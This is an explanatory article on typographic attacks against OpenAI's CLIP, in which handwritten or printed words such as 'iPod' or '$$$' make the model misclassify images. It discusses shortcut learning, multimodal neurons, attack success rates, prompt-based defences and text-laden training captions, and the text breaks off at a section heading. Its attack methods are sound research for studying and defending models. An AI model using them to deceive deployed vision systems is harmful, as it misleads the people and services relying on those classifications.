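# Typographic attacks as shortcut learning and concept entanglement

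## Shortcuts, cues and how CLIP classifies an image

A typographic attack adds a written word to an image, or to an object in front of a camera, so that a computer vision model outputs what the word names instead of what the picture shows. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* for a weakness they had found in CLIP, an image model OpenAI had released two months earlier. In their best-known example, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" label as an iPod.

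The error resembles many others in neural networks, which often learn rules that give the right answer throughout training for a reason nobody intended, and that fail when circumstances change. Researchers call this shortcut learning. In CLIP, Goh and colleagues found units that respond to a concept whether it appears in a photograph, in a drawing or as a written name. This kind of abstraction normally counts as a strength, but if one internal representation combines evidence from pictures and print, it may also lead to the mistakes that come with print. Whether those mistakes are unavoidable depends on what a shortcut is, how CLIP arrives at a label, and what it means for a picture and a word to share a representation.

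### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut by the tests it passes and fails. They illustrate this with a toy task of telling stars from moons in pictures. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. People typically go by shape, but a plain three-layer network learned the positions instead. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing when the researchers placed the shapes elsewhere.

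Any trained network implements a decision rule, a mapping from inputs to answers. The candidate rules for the toy task fall into four groups:

| Kind of rule | Training pictures | New pictures from the same source | Pictures from a changed source | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-solution | fails | fails | fails | Answer "star" whenever there is a white pixel |
| Overfitting rule | works | fails | fails | Memorise each training picture |
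| Shortcut | works | works | fails | Go by position, or count white pixels |
| Intended rule | works | works | works | Go by shape |

Most benchmarks test a network only on new pictures from the same source as its training pictures. Researchers shuffle one pool of data and split it into a training set and a test set, so that both follow the same distribution ("independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.). Such a test can detect a network that has memorised its training pictures, but not whether a network uses position or shape, because the two agree in the test pictures as well. To find out, researchers have to change the source of the test pictures. The position rule fails when the shapes are moved, and the pixel-count rule fails when their sizes vary, but the shape rule works in both cases.

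Nothing in the training pictures indicates that shape is the intended rule, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended rule depends on who is looking, even if people often agree about it. People agree less about how a model should treat printed words than about how it should classify stars. Relying on text is the right rule for someone who wants to inventory products from photographs of their packaging, but it is a shortcut for someone sorting fruit.

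A network that has learned a shortcut still generalises, but in a way that people did not want. For example, standard networks label certain abstract patterns "guitar" with high certainty, although no such pattern occurred in training.

A shortcut requires a regularity in the data and training that leads the network to use it. If nearly every photographed cow stands on grass, detecting grass is a good way to score well on cows, and Geirhos and colleagues argue that such regularities persist even in datasets that are orders of magnitude larger. A network that learns to tell classes apart can use any feature that suffices and ignore the rest of the object. Which feature it uses depends on its architecture, its training data, the optimiser and the loss function, which is the quantity that training reduces. For example, convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere in a picture, so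 they would not have learned the position rule. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor, and CLIP is also trained with a form of it.

### Cues

A cue is a property of the input that can support a decision. In a kitchen with jars of salt and sugar, for example, the label and the taste are both cues to a jar's contents. A cue's predictivity is how often it is right. If the label is right for 98 jars in 100 and the taste for all of them, their predictivities are 98% and 100%. A cue's availability is how easily it can be perceived. The label is less predictive than the taste but more available, because a cook can read it from across the room but has to open the jar to taste what's inside.

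A cue conflict is an input on which cues that usually agree indicate different answers, so the response shows which cue is being used. For example, a cook who identifies ingredients only by their labels is normally indistinguishable from one who tastes everything, because label and taste agree. If someone refills the salt jar with sugar, the difference shows. Researchers test image classifiers in the same way. The standard test uses an image of a cat with an elephant's skin, which ordinary classifiers tend to classify as "elephant".

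Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, put both notions into numbers. Let the right answer $y$ be either +1 or −1 and let $z_i$ be the value of cue $i$. The predictivity of the cue is

$$\rho_i = \Pr\big(y = \operatorname{sign}(z_i)\big),$$

the probability that the sign of the cue gives the right answer, which is 0.98 for the labels in the kitchen. To vary availability they change how the cue enters the input. They can amplify it, by making its signal larger or repeating it, or they can bury it under nonlinear transformations that a network would have to undo. In a picture, the number of pixels that an object covers works as amplification. With enough availability, a network can come to prefer the less predictive of two cues.

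In practice, a cue's availability is not fully independent of how well it predicts the right answer. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a misleading cue rose with its correlation to the right answer. If the same holds for printed words, a word that nearly always matches the object beside it is both a better predictor and easier to pick up.

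Using such a cue is not a mistake in itself. When two cues are informative, the statistically best classifier may well give some weight to both, so Hermann and colleagues count only reliance beyond that classifier's as bias. They call the cue itself a "shortcut", whereas Geirhos and colleagues use the term for the decision rule. The second definition suits printed words better, because good and bad rules can use the same printed word.

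### How CLIP matches pictures with text

Image classifiers before CLIP mostly chose from a list of categories fixed in advance. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, replaced the list with ordinary language. They collected 400 million image-text pairs from public internet sources. The text of each pair had to contain one of 500,000 search queries, and they took at most 20,000 pairs per query to keep the collection roughly balanced.

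CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of numbers, and the text encoder does the same for a caption. A final linear step maps both vectors into a shared space, and the program rescales each to length one. CLIP scores how well a picture and a caption match by taking the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

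Training runs in batches of $N$ = 32,768 pairs. For each batch the encoders produce $N$ image vectors $u_i$ and $N$ caption vectors $v_j$, and the program compares every image with every caption, about a billion combinations in all. Only $N$ of these belong together. Each image thus becomes a multiple-choice question with 32,768 options, and the loss for the images is

$$L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s\,u_i\cdot v_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s\,u_i\cdot v_j)}.$$

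For vectors of length one, the product $u_i\cdot v_j$ is the cosine of the angle between them. The fraction is a softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Its value is the probability that the model gives to the true caption. A second term, $L_{\text{text}}$, is computed the same way for each caption over all the images, and the total loss is the average of the two terms. Lowering the loss pulls matching vectors together and pushes the $N^2-N$ mismatched pairs apart. Training also adjusts the scale $s$, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100 because larger values made training unstable.

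CLIP's developers first tried to predict the words of each caption. That model learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted which words a caption contained regardless of order. Switching from prediction to matching made the simpler model another four times as efficient. Matching also constrains the model less. An image's vector only has to be closer to its own caption's vector than to those of 32,767 other captions, and the loss does not depend on which features of the image made it so. The model can match a photograph of a stop sign to the caption "stop sign" using the red octagon, the letters, or both.

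Zero-shot classification reuses the matching task on classes for which CLIP has had no specific training. The user writes one description $t_k$ for each of $K$ classes, usually by putting the class name into the template "A photo of a {label}." With $f$ for the image encoder and $g$ for the text encoder, the probability of class $k$ for a picture $x$ is

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(s\cos(f(x),g(t_k))\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(s\cos(f(x),g(t_j))\big)},$$

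and the model returns the class with the highest value. The template helps because captions rarely consist of a single word, and because single words are ambiguous: ImageNet has one class for cranes that fly and another for cranes on building sites. It raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percent, and combining 80 different templates added a further 3.5 percent. The best CLIP model reached 76.2 percent, level with the original ResNet-50, a widely used network that had trained on ImageNet's own 1.28 million labelled examples.

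Small differences in angle decide the outcome. Suppose that $s$ is 100, that the user supplies only the descriptions "apple" and "iPod", and that a picture has cosines of 0.26 and 0.23 with them (all cosines here are invented). The exponents differ by 3, so the odds are about 20 to 1 for "apple", which gets 95 percent. If a printed word raises the "iPod" cosine by 0.06, the odds reverse to about 20 to 1 for "iPod". The probabilities cover only the descriptions the user supplies, so CLIP cannot answer "an apple with a label on it" unless the user has included it.

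Radford and colleagues already knew that CLIP had learned to recognise text in pictures. On benchmarks for that skill, they found that putting quotation marks around the word in the description helped. But the quotation marks change only the text vector. The image encoder does not receive the descriptions, so a picture of a labelled apple gets the same vector whether the user wants to identify the fruit or read the label.

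Radford and colleagues trained eight image encoders. Five were versions of ResNet, a convolutional design, and three were image transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) had adapted the transformer from language processing to pictures. An image transformer cuts the picture into square patches (a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels) and turns each patch into a vector that also encodes the patch's position. It then adds one more vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch. In every layer, several attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over all the positions, which sum to one, and passes on the weighted average of their contents. The Large version has 24 layers with 16 heads each. After the last layer, the vector at the class token serves as the summary of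 the picture.

This design lets researchers trace where the summary comes from. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) expresses attention's contribution to the class token as a sum, with one term for each layer, head and image position. Each term lies in the space that images and texts share, so a researcher can compare a single head's output with a written description. The ResNet versions of CLIP have attention heads only in the final layer, which pools the image into one vector. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) applies a similar decomposition to that layer. This is useful because the study that introduced typographic attacks focused on a ResNet.

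### Multimodal neurons and concept entanglement

In 2005 neuroscientists reported cells in the human brain that responded to a particular person, such as the actress Halle Berry, in photographs, drawings and the letters of her name. Goh and colleagues found units in CLIP's image encoder that respond in a similar way and called them multimodal neurons. One responds to Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and a picture of the word "spider". A person detector in an older network, Inception v1, responded to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawn faces or text. CLIP's multimodal neurons respond to text that appears in the image, and its text encoder is not involved.

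The route from such a unit to a label is short. Leaving aside where things are in the picture, Goh and colleagues approximate the match between an image and a description by

$$\text{score} = \frac{x^{\top} W\, t}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert},$$

where $x$ lists the activity of the units in the last layer but one, $t$ is the text vector and $W$ is a fixed matrix. For a given description, $Wt$ gives each unit a weight, and the unit adds its activity times that weight to the numerator. If the letters "spider" excite the Spider-Man unit as much as the costume does, they add as much to it. Individual units carry a good deal of information in this way. A deliberately crude classifier in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, with three units per class on average, had the right ImageNet class among its first five guesses 56.4 percent of the time.

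However, a concept need not have its own unit. CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise with a combination of units rather than a dedicated one. OpenAI's blog post accompanying the article adds that CLIP often recognises photographs from San Francisco, although OpenAI's researchers could not find a San Francisco neuron. The broader notion is a shared concept pathway, the part of a network through which evidence from different cues reaches one representation, whether that is a single unit or a pattern across many.

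Concept entanglement occurs when a word and the object it names affect the same internal representation, and the model confuses them as a result. A multimodal neuron responds to both, but that alone does not mean the model confuses them. Let $o$ be the evidence for an object in the picture, $w$ the evidence for its printed name, and $c = o + w$ the activity of a neuron that responds to both. A classifier that uses only $c$ cannot distinguish a spider from the word "spider", but one that also receives $w$ separately can subtract it to recover $o$. CLIP's upper layers contain units for letter patterns, such as the ending "-ing", so they retain some separate information about print, but the classification may not use it.

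In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) directly measured how closely CLIP's image encoder associates written words with the things they name. They used the image encoder alone to match photographs with pictures of words, for instance a playground with the written word "playground". It chose the right word for 15.6 percent of photographs in Places 365, a collection of scenes, and 10.6 percent in ImageNet. Guessing would succeed less than 0.3 percent of the time on either dataset. When the class names went through the text encoder instead, the same model reached 37.3 percent on Places 365 and 56.7 percent on ImageNet. The image encoder therefore does associate written words with the things they name, but far from completely.

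Some evidence also points against entanglement. *Language-biased image classification* (2022) compared the encoder's responses to pictures with and without overlaid words, and concluded that CLIP represents word forms differently from visual content. Materzyńska and colleagues themselves found that CLIP could match nonsense strings with pictures of those strings, which suggests that it processes spelling partly apart from meaning. Entanglement is better understood as a matter of degree, and a high attack success rate does not by itself establish how much of the representation is shared.

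Neural networks also contain polysemantic units, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines as units that respond to several unrelated input properties. Inception v1 has a unit that responds to cat heads and cars, and Goh and colleagues concluded that it was not detecting a feature the two share. A spider and the written word "spider", by contrast, are related, and a caption may use the word for a picture of either. Training on captions therefore favors representing them together, which it does not do for cats and cars. This makes the resulting errors easier to predict, since anyone can guess which word might make CLIP classify an object as an iPod, while nobody could guess from the meaning of "cat" that cars would activate the same unit.

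Goh and colleagues examined 50 units from the final convolutional layers of CLIP models and judged 76 percent to be interpretable as one concept, 18 percent polysemantic and 6 percent not yet interpretable. Because the sample is small, the true share of single-concept units could be between 64 and 88 percent. They also found units that were hard to classify as either single-concept or polysemantic, such as one for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which seem to be linked by spelling rather than meaning.

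### Three strengths of the inheritance claim

OpenAI wrote in 2021 that the ability of CLIP's units to generalise across literal and symbolic forms "may be a double-edged sword". The worry is that a shared concept takes on the shortcuts of its strongest cue, the cue that moves the representation most. This claim has three versions of differing strength, and different evidence bears on each.

The necessity claim is that a shared concept must inherit the shortcuts of its strongest cue. It would be refuted by one network in which word and object demonstrably share a representation, but which still classifies an image by the object when the two conflict. Sharing a representation does not by itself entail the claim, as subtracting $w$ from $c$ shows. A defender must also argue that trained networks never keep separate information about printed text, or never use it.

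The default claim is that ordinary training produces inheritance, where ordinary training means training for accuracy on data as collected, with no measures against the cue. A single exception is only weak evidence against this claim. The claim depends on how regularly the error appears across models, datasets and sizes, and on whether the error weakens when words and the things they name seldom appear together in the training data.

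The repair claim is that inheritance happens and people can undo it, but with some drawback. The repair may reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures, require extra data and computation, or remove the model's ability to recognise text at all, which would be a serious loss in a model that has to deal with road signs. The repair claim is compatible with the default claim, but it is compatible with the necessity claim only if every successful repair works by breaking up the shared concept. Researchers therefore need to check both whether a repair stops the attacks and whether the word and the object still share one representation afterwards.

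## The apple labelled iPod

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. When CLIP also turned out to use printed words to classify pictures, he suggested attacking it with deliberately wrong words. His colleague Chelsea Voss ran the tests, according to the contribution notes in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. The same team was cataloguing CLIP's multimodal neurons. It chose some of the words based on these neurons, and also attributed the attacks' success to them.

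### Finding units that respond to a thing and its name

Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in every CLIP model they examined, but focused on a mid-sized ResNet called RN50x4. To learn what a neuron responds to, they searched a dataset for the images that activated it most. They also turned English words into images and recorded which had the strongest effect. Finally, they used feature visualisation, in which an optimiser adjusts the pixels of an artificial image to maximise the neuron's activity.

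Feature visualisation works poorly for a unit that responds to several kinds of images, because the result tends to mix them or show only one. The team therefore developed a version of the method that steers the image towards a theme, such as faces, logos or text. They collected pictures on the theme and trained a simple classifier on CLIP's lower layers to distinguish them from ordinary photographs. They then optimised the image both to activate the unit and to be classified as matching the theme. Running the method once with the face theme and once with the text theme can show whether a unit responds to a person's face, their name or both.

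These methods mostly show what activates a unit most strongly, which may not be typical of its behaviour. For a unit that responds to Donald Trump, the team collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and sorted them by hand. More than 90 percent of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations were related to him. Strong activity was thus a fairly reliable sign of the concept, but weaker activity could also come from associates such as Mike Pence.

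The best-known attack uses unit 1330, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron. It responds to piggy banks and to the string "\$\$\$". ImageNet has a class for piggy banks but none for finance, so a classifier that uses this unit to recognise piggy banks will also treat dollar signs as some evidence of a piggy bank. Another unit responds to waste containers, to the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage", and to necklaces.

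### Attacks with handwritten and printed words

Goh and colleagues put wrong handwritten labels on several common items and classified photographs of them with CLIP. One item was a Granny Smith apple. "Granny Smith" and "iPod" are both ImageNet classes. CLIP classified the apple correctly without a label. With the "iPod" label, it chose "iPod", with near certainty according to the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research. Gizmodo reported that CLIP was more confident in this wrong answer than in the right one.

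To measure how often such attacks succeed, the team automated them. They took 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set and printed the same text on each image at eight fixed positions, always in the same font. An attack succeeded if it made the target class the most probable one. Images that CLIP had already assigned to the target class did not count. Without added text, the classifier was right on 74.2 percent of the images.

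In one of their examples, the word "pizza" appears eight times on a picture of a chihuahua:

| Class | Probability without text | Probability with "pizza" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chihuahua | 17.5% | 1.5% |
| French bulldog | 7.3% | 0.5% |
| Italian greyhound | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Pizza | at most 1.9% | 83.7% |
| Pretzel | at most 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Broccoli | at most 1.9% | 1.2% |

(The upper limits are given because these classes were not among the nine most probable.) The classifier did not assign a high probability to any breed to begin with, so the text did not have to override a confident answer. The text also made "pretzel" and "broccoli" much more probable relative to "chihuahua", although neither is spelled like "pizza". In another example, the classifier assigned 95.5 percent to "iPod" and 0.2 percent to "meerkat" for a picture of a meerkat with the word "iPod" on it.

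The team found words for these attacks in two ways. They looked for units that seemed sensitive to particular text, which led to "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs. They also tried short ImageNet class names, which produced working attacks with "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod", "shark" and "library". Success varied widely between words:

| Target class | Added text | Share of pixels changed | Success rate |
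| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | \$\$\$ | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Goh and colleagues report a 97 percent success rate for their best attacks, slightly above the figure for "trash". The share of pixels includes only those that the letters altered. The text appears eight times, so it spreads across much more of the image than 7 or 8 percent might suggest.

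The famous examples make the attack look more effective than the table does. Vice's *ultra sophisticated computer vision defeated by pen and paper* reports that OpenAI's researchers added dollar signs to images of a poodle, a chainsaw, horse chestnuts and vaulted ceilings, and the model labelled them all piggy banks. Across 1,000 images, the same attack worked a little more than a third of the time.

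Printed text seems a fair substitute for handwriting. *SCAM* (2025), which introduced a dataset of 1,162 photographs of real-world typographic attacks across hundreds of object categories, found that synthetic attacks closely resemble handwritten ones.

*Reading Isn't Believing* (Noever and Noever, 2021) independently repeated the apple experiment with the word "bee". CLIP classified one such apple as a bee with more than 98 percent confidence. It also predicted "bee" when the label read "beetle", which was not an exact class name, though this could be due to the spelling as much as the meaning. The size of the text also mattered. A small "bike" on a picture of a Model T Ford lowered CLIP's confidence but didn't change its top prediction, whereas "mountain bike" and "oxcart" in larger letters did.

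Noever and Noever describe CLIP's behaviour as "read first, look later", but some of their pictures don't fit that description. In one based on *Charlotte's Web*, where a spider writes words in its web, CLIP labelled the picture "garden spider" with 81 percent confidence despite the writing. They tested individual pictures rather than measuring success rates, so their work confirms that the effect is easy to reproduce but doesn't show how common it is.

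Text is also not the most powerful way to mislead CLIP. Stanislav Fort's *Pixels still beat text* compared handwritten stickers with adversarial perturbations, which are changes to the pixels too small for a person to notice. The perturbations could change CLIP's answer even when a sticker in the image named the right class. Adding a new sticker changed it back, and Fort could keep alternating the two, with the latest attack usually determining the result. Unlike these perturbations, typographic attacks require no access to the model and no computation, so anyone with a pen can try one.

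### Why a small push is enough

In zero-shot classification, the odds between two classes depend only on the difference between their cosines with the image. If $a$ is the cosine for "apple" and $b$ the cosine for "iPod", then

$$\frac{p(\text{apple})}{p(\text{iPod})}=\exp\big(s\,(a-b)\big).$$

Many descriptions of CLIP give a temperature of 0.01 instead, as *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) does, which amounts to a scale $s$ of 100. Take again the invented apple with a cosine lead of 0.03, and let $\delta$ be the net push from the label, that is, how much it raises $b$ relative to $a$. The odds become $\exp(100\,(0.03-\delta))$, which gives the following values:

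| Net push $\delta$ | Odds | Probability of "apple" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 to 1 for "apple" | 95% |
| 0.02 | 3 to 1 for "apple" | 73% |
| 0.03 | even | 50% |
| 0.04 | 3 to 1 for "iPod" | 27% |
| 0.06 | 20 to 1 for "iPod" | 5% |
| 0.08 | 148 to 1 for "iPod" | 0.7% |

A push of 0.02 lowers the classifier's confidence but doesn't change its answer, as with the small "bike" on the Model T. A push of 0.04 reverses the answer, and 0.08 raises confidence in the new answer to nearly 100%. A fairly small change in the image vector can therefore produce near-total confidence in "iPod", so that confidence doesn't mean the evidence for the apple has disappeared.

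In the chihuahua example, "chihuahua" was at least 9 times as probable as "pizza" without text in the image, and "pizza" was about 56 times as probable as "chihuahua" with it. The text changed the odds by a factor of more than 500. In a zero-shot classifier with a scale of 100, this would take a change of only about 0.06 in the difference between the two labels' cosine similarities to the image, each of which ranges from −1 to 1.

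### What the experiments support

OpenAI explains the attacks as a "fallacy of abstraction". CLIP's units generalise from literal to symbolic forms, so text alone can activate them and give the classifier the evidence that the object normally would.

Goh and colleagues tested much of this directly. They showed units pictures of words and measured the units' responses. They also added text to 1,000 images and changed nothing else, so the text almost certainly caused the changes in classification. In a separate part of the study, on how CLIP represents emotions, they fed the network a blank image, artificially raised the activity of the unit that seemed most important for an emotion word, and confirmed that the word's score increased. Individual units can therefore influence how strongly CLIP matches an image with a text.

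They did not do the equivalent for the attacks. OpenAI writes of "forcing the finance neuron to fire", but the researchers did so by putting dollar signs in the image, which presumably affect many other units as well. To establish that the finance unit is responsible, they would have had to switch it off and check whether the model still classified the dog as a piggy bank, and they reported no such ablation. Later researchers did switch off components, but these were attention heads in image transformers. The claim that the finance unit makes the attack work is therefore an inference from what activates the unit and what the classifier then outputs.

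*Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of robots that use CLIP, offers a competing account in which text in an image can activate text-like features, which compete with the visual evidence in determining the final similarity score. No unit has to respond to both words and objects. CLIP might have one unit for the printed word "pizza" and another for the food, with both pushing the image vector towards the description "a photo of a pizza". The attack would produce the same outputs, but the word and the object would be much less entangled and easier to separate.

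The success rates in the table help to decide between these accounts because they come from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the image encoder's output with labelled examples. Radford and colleagues note that zero-shot classification also amounts to a linear classifier, but one whose weights come from the text encoder. A linear probe for ImageNet learns its weights from photographs and their class labels, which are numbers rather than descriptions such as "piggy bank". It will give weight to a print-only unit only if that unit helps to classify ImageNet's photographs.

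Some of the words might appear in photographs of their classes. Waste containers sometimes have "trash" written on them, and photographs of libraries may include a sign. But few photographs of Siamese cats are likely to contain the word "meow", and few piggy banks have three dollar signs on them. If such text still raises these classes, the most plausible reason is that it activates something that the cats and piggy banks also activate. "Meow" and the dollar signs are therefore the best evidence for a shared representation, even though they have the lowest success rates in the table. The attack with "trash" has a higher success rate, at 95.4 percent, but is harder to interpret.

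Pictures of words provide further evidence that the encoder connects print with meaning. Goh and colleagues took the encoder's activity for a picture of a word and subtracted the average over 10,000 English words. The nearest neighbours of "Xbox" then included "Gaming", "Nintendo" and "Playstation". The subtraction was necessary because the pictures all show black text on a white background, which made their vectors very similar. For one pair of words, subtracting the average lowered the cosine similarity from about 0.98 to 0.52. So the encoder also responds strongly to the presence of text, and a classifier could in principle use this to discount the text's meaning.

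### The missing description

Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter and worked at DeepMind at the time, objected to how people described the result and cautioned against saying that CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod. CLIP had to complete a caption with a single ImageNet class, and no class covers an apple with a note saying "iPod". It might represent both the apple and the note and still choose "iPod". A commenter, Gwern Branwen, replied that others had already shown that better descriptions greatly reduce the errors.

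*Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 500 ImageNet images, each with the name of a random wrong class printed on it. At first CLIP could choose only between "an image of {label}" and "an image of {typo}", where {label} is the true class and {typo} the printed one. The researchers then added two descriptions: "an image of {label} with a word {typo} written on top of it" and "an image of {typo} with a word {typo} written on top of it". They report that zero-shot classification improved by 30 percent for the smaller of two CLIP models and by 58 percent for the larger.

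Both new descriptions mention the printed word, so the word raises both cosines, and the object can determine which is higher. Since the image vector does not depend on the descriptions, it must already have contained the information about the object. If the encoder had produced identical vectors for a labelled apple and a real iPod, no descriptions could have distinguished them.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the limited information in the descriptions, not in CLIP's image encoder. They support this with heat maps in which the highlighted region moves from a cat's face to the written word "dog" as the description changes, which they interpret as the text guiding the encoder's attention. But the descriptions do not affect the encoder, so the maps only show which regions of the image contribute most to its match with a particular description.

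Their remedy also requires the user to know which word is on the object, and someone sorting fruit could not write a description for every possible note. *Defense-Prefix* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) avoids this by inserting a learned token before each class name, and it leaves CLIP's parameters unchanged. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* reports significantly higher accuracy on datasets of typographic attacks. This is stronger evidence for Shah's point, since the improvement comes entirely from changing the text prompt while the classes remain the same.

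Even so, the class list doesn't fully explain the error. A person who has to choose between "a photo of an apple" and "a photo of an iPod" can still answer correctly, although neither description mentions the note, because only one of the two objects is in the picture. Wording explains the dollar-sign error even less well, since a picture of a dog with "\$\$\$" printed on it contains neither a piggy bank nor the words "piggy bank".

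The objection also does not explain the linear probe's errors. The probe had to choose among ImageNet's classes too, but it had learned them from labelled photographs, so a badly worded description could not have misled it. It still chose "waste container" for 95.4 percent of the images with "trash" on them. The objection is right that CLIP retains information about the apple, and poor descriptions probably account for a large part of the zero-shot errors. But the probe had access to much of the same visual information and still gave the text too much weight.

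### How well the case fits the definition

The linear probe fits the definition of a shortcut fairly well. Its intended rule is to name the main object, and it was right on about three quarters of ordinary validation images, but it often failed once the team added text. The objects were still visible, so the intended rule would still have worked. The probe's high accuracy on ordinary images may owe little to text, but the definition covers the classifier's whole decision rule, and that rule failed when the text and the object disagreed.

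CLIP's sensitivity to printed text helps when the text matches the image. Fort also put stickers with the correct class name on the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy rose from 87.37 percent to 100 percent. Without the stickers, CLIP had misclassified about one image in eight, and the stickers corrected all of these errors.

Zero-shot CLIP is a less clear case than the probe, because its training task was to match images with captions. Someone who posts a photograph of an apple with an "iPod" note on it may well mention the iPod in the caption, since the note is what makes the picture unusual. "iPod" could then be a reasonable match given CLIP's training, and a mistake only for a user who wants to identify the fruit. How reasonable it is depends on how often the words in CLIP's training images also appeared in their captions,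 which Goh and colleagues did not measure.

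## Training captions that repeat the words in the picture

OpenAI did not release the 400 million image-text pairs it used to train CLIP, so outsiders cannot count how often the captions repeat words that appear in the images. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) instead studied LAION-2B, the most popular open collection of such pairs at the time. They found text in more than half of its nearly two billion images, and the captions often repeated that text.

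### Why reading helps to match captions

One LAION-2B caption is "Best Sheep Trainer Alive Frosted Glass Mug", and its first four words appear in the picture. When a model has to pick this caption out of a training batch, recognising the mug narrows the choice, but a large batch may contain several captions about mugs. Reading the printed words probably leaves only one caption, so the words can be a more predictive cue than the object for this task.

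Print is probably also highly available, since letters have strong contrast and vary less between pictures than most objects do. Results in *SCAM* are consistent with this. Image transformers trained on LAION-2B were generally easier to mislead if they cut pictures into smaller patches, which should make small letters easier to resolve. The Base model classified 74.7 percent of the attacked photographs correctly with 32-pixel patches and 69.2 percent with 16-pixel patches. Researchers can set predictivity and availability by hand in small experiments, but the two are hard to separate in web data.

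Captions that use the same word for an object and for its printed name also push a model to represent the two together, as with a spider and the word "spider". This can happen even if no picture in the data shows the object beside its name. Networks can learn to rely on watermarks without captions, but captions give the printed word and the object the same training target.

### Counting the repeated words

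Lin and colleagues ran text-recognition software on every image and compared the words it found with the caption. If $C$ is the set of words in the caption and $O$ the set of words in the image, the share of repeated words is

$$r = \frac{|C\cap O|}{|C|}.$$

For the sheep trainer's mug, $r$ is 4/7, or 57 percent. The software sometimes misreads a letter, which makes an exact comparison miss the word. Lin and colleagues therefore also made a fuzzy comparison, which allows for small differences in spelling. They applied the same procedure to CC12M, a smaller collection whose makers had filtered it with rules and without using CLIP:

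| | LAION-2B | CC12M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images examined | 1.99 billion | 9.2 million |
| Images containing text | 54.6% | 37.1% |
| Caption words also in the image, exact | 15.4% | 6.2% |
| Caption words also in the image, fuzzy | 30.5% | 16.8% |
| The same for images with text, exact | 28.2% | 15.9% |
| The same for images with text, fuzzy | 55.8% | 43.0% |

The exact figure is probably too low because of misread words, while the fuzzy one may include different words with similar spellings. Both count a shared "the" as much as a shared name. Of the LAION-2B images with text, 61 percent had at least one exact word in common with their captions. (The article's introduction says over 90 percent, which its own counts do not support.)

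A smaller check by hand gives a similar picture. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, sorted 500 LAION pairs by what connected the image to the caption:

| What matches the caption | Share of pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Visual content, no text in the image | 46.7% |
| Visual content, with unrelated text in the image | 9.8% |
| Both visual content and text | 19.1% |
| Text only | 20.7% |
| Nothing | 3.7% |

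In about a fifth of the image-caption pairs, many of them book covers, a model could match the image to its caption only by reading the text in the image. In another fifth, it could use either the text or the other visual content.

None of this establishes how often captions in CLIP's own training data repeat the words in the picture. OpenAI selected its image-caption pairs with search queries, whereas LAION selected its pairs with CLIP, which may have increased the share of repeated text. CC12M suggests that repetition is common even without a CLIP filter, though considerably less common than in LAION.

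### Painting over the text

Lin and colleagues removed the text from images to find out how much it contributes to CLIP's scores. They filled each area of text with colours from its surroundings, then used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to score the altered image against the original caption. As a control, they used the outlines of text from other images to choose which areas of an image to fill, instead of filling its own text.

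| Images | Mean CLIP score |
| --- | --- |
| Without text | 0.322 |
| With text, unaltered | 0.336 |
| With text, all text removed | 0.297 |
| With text, random areas removed | 0.326 |
| With text, only repeated words removed | 0.299 |
| With text, smaller random areas removed | 0.334 |

Removing the text lowered the picture's score by 0.038, while painting over random areas lowered it by only 0.010, so the drop doesn't come mainly from hiding part of the picture or leaving smudges. With CLIP's scale of 100, the 0.029 difference changes the odds against a competing caption by a factor of about 17, provided the competitor's score stays the same. The repeated words account for nearly all of the effect. Removing them lowered the score by 0.037, compared with 0.002 for random areas of matching size.

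The control is imperfect because text often sits on the object itself, such as the label on a bottle, so removing it may erase more useful visual detail than painting over a random area. LAION also included only pairs that this same model scored highly, which favours pairs whose score was raised by text in the image. CC12M avoids this second problem. Removing all text from its images lowered the average score across the whole collection from 0.302 to 0.291. Only 37 percent of the images contain text, so the average drop for those images is about 0.03, but Lin and colleagues report no random control for this test.

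Some images, including one of a bag with the name "Emily" on it, matched their captions better after the researchers removed the text.

### Training on more or less repeated text

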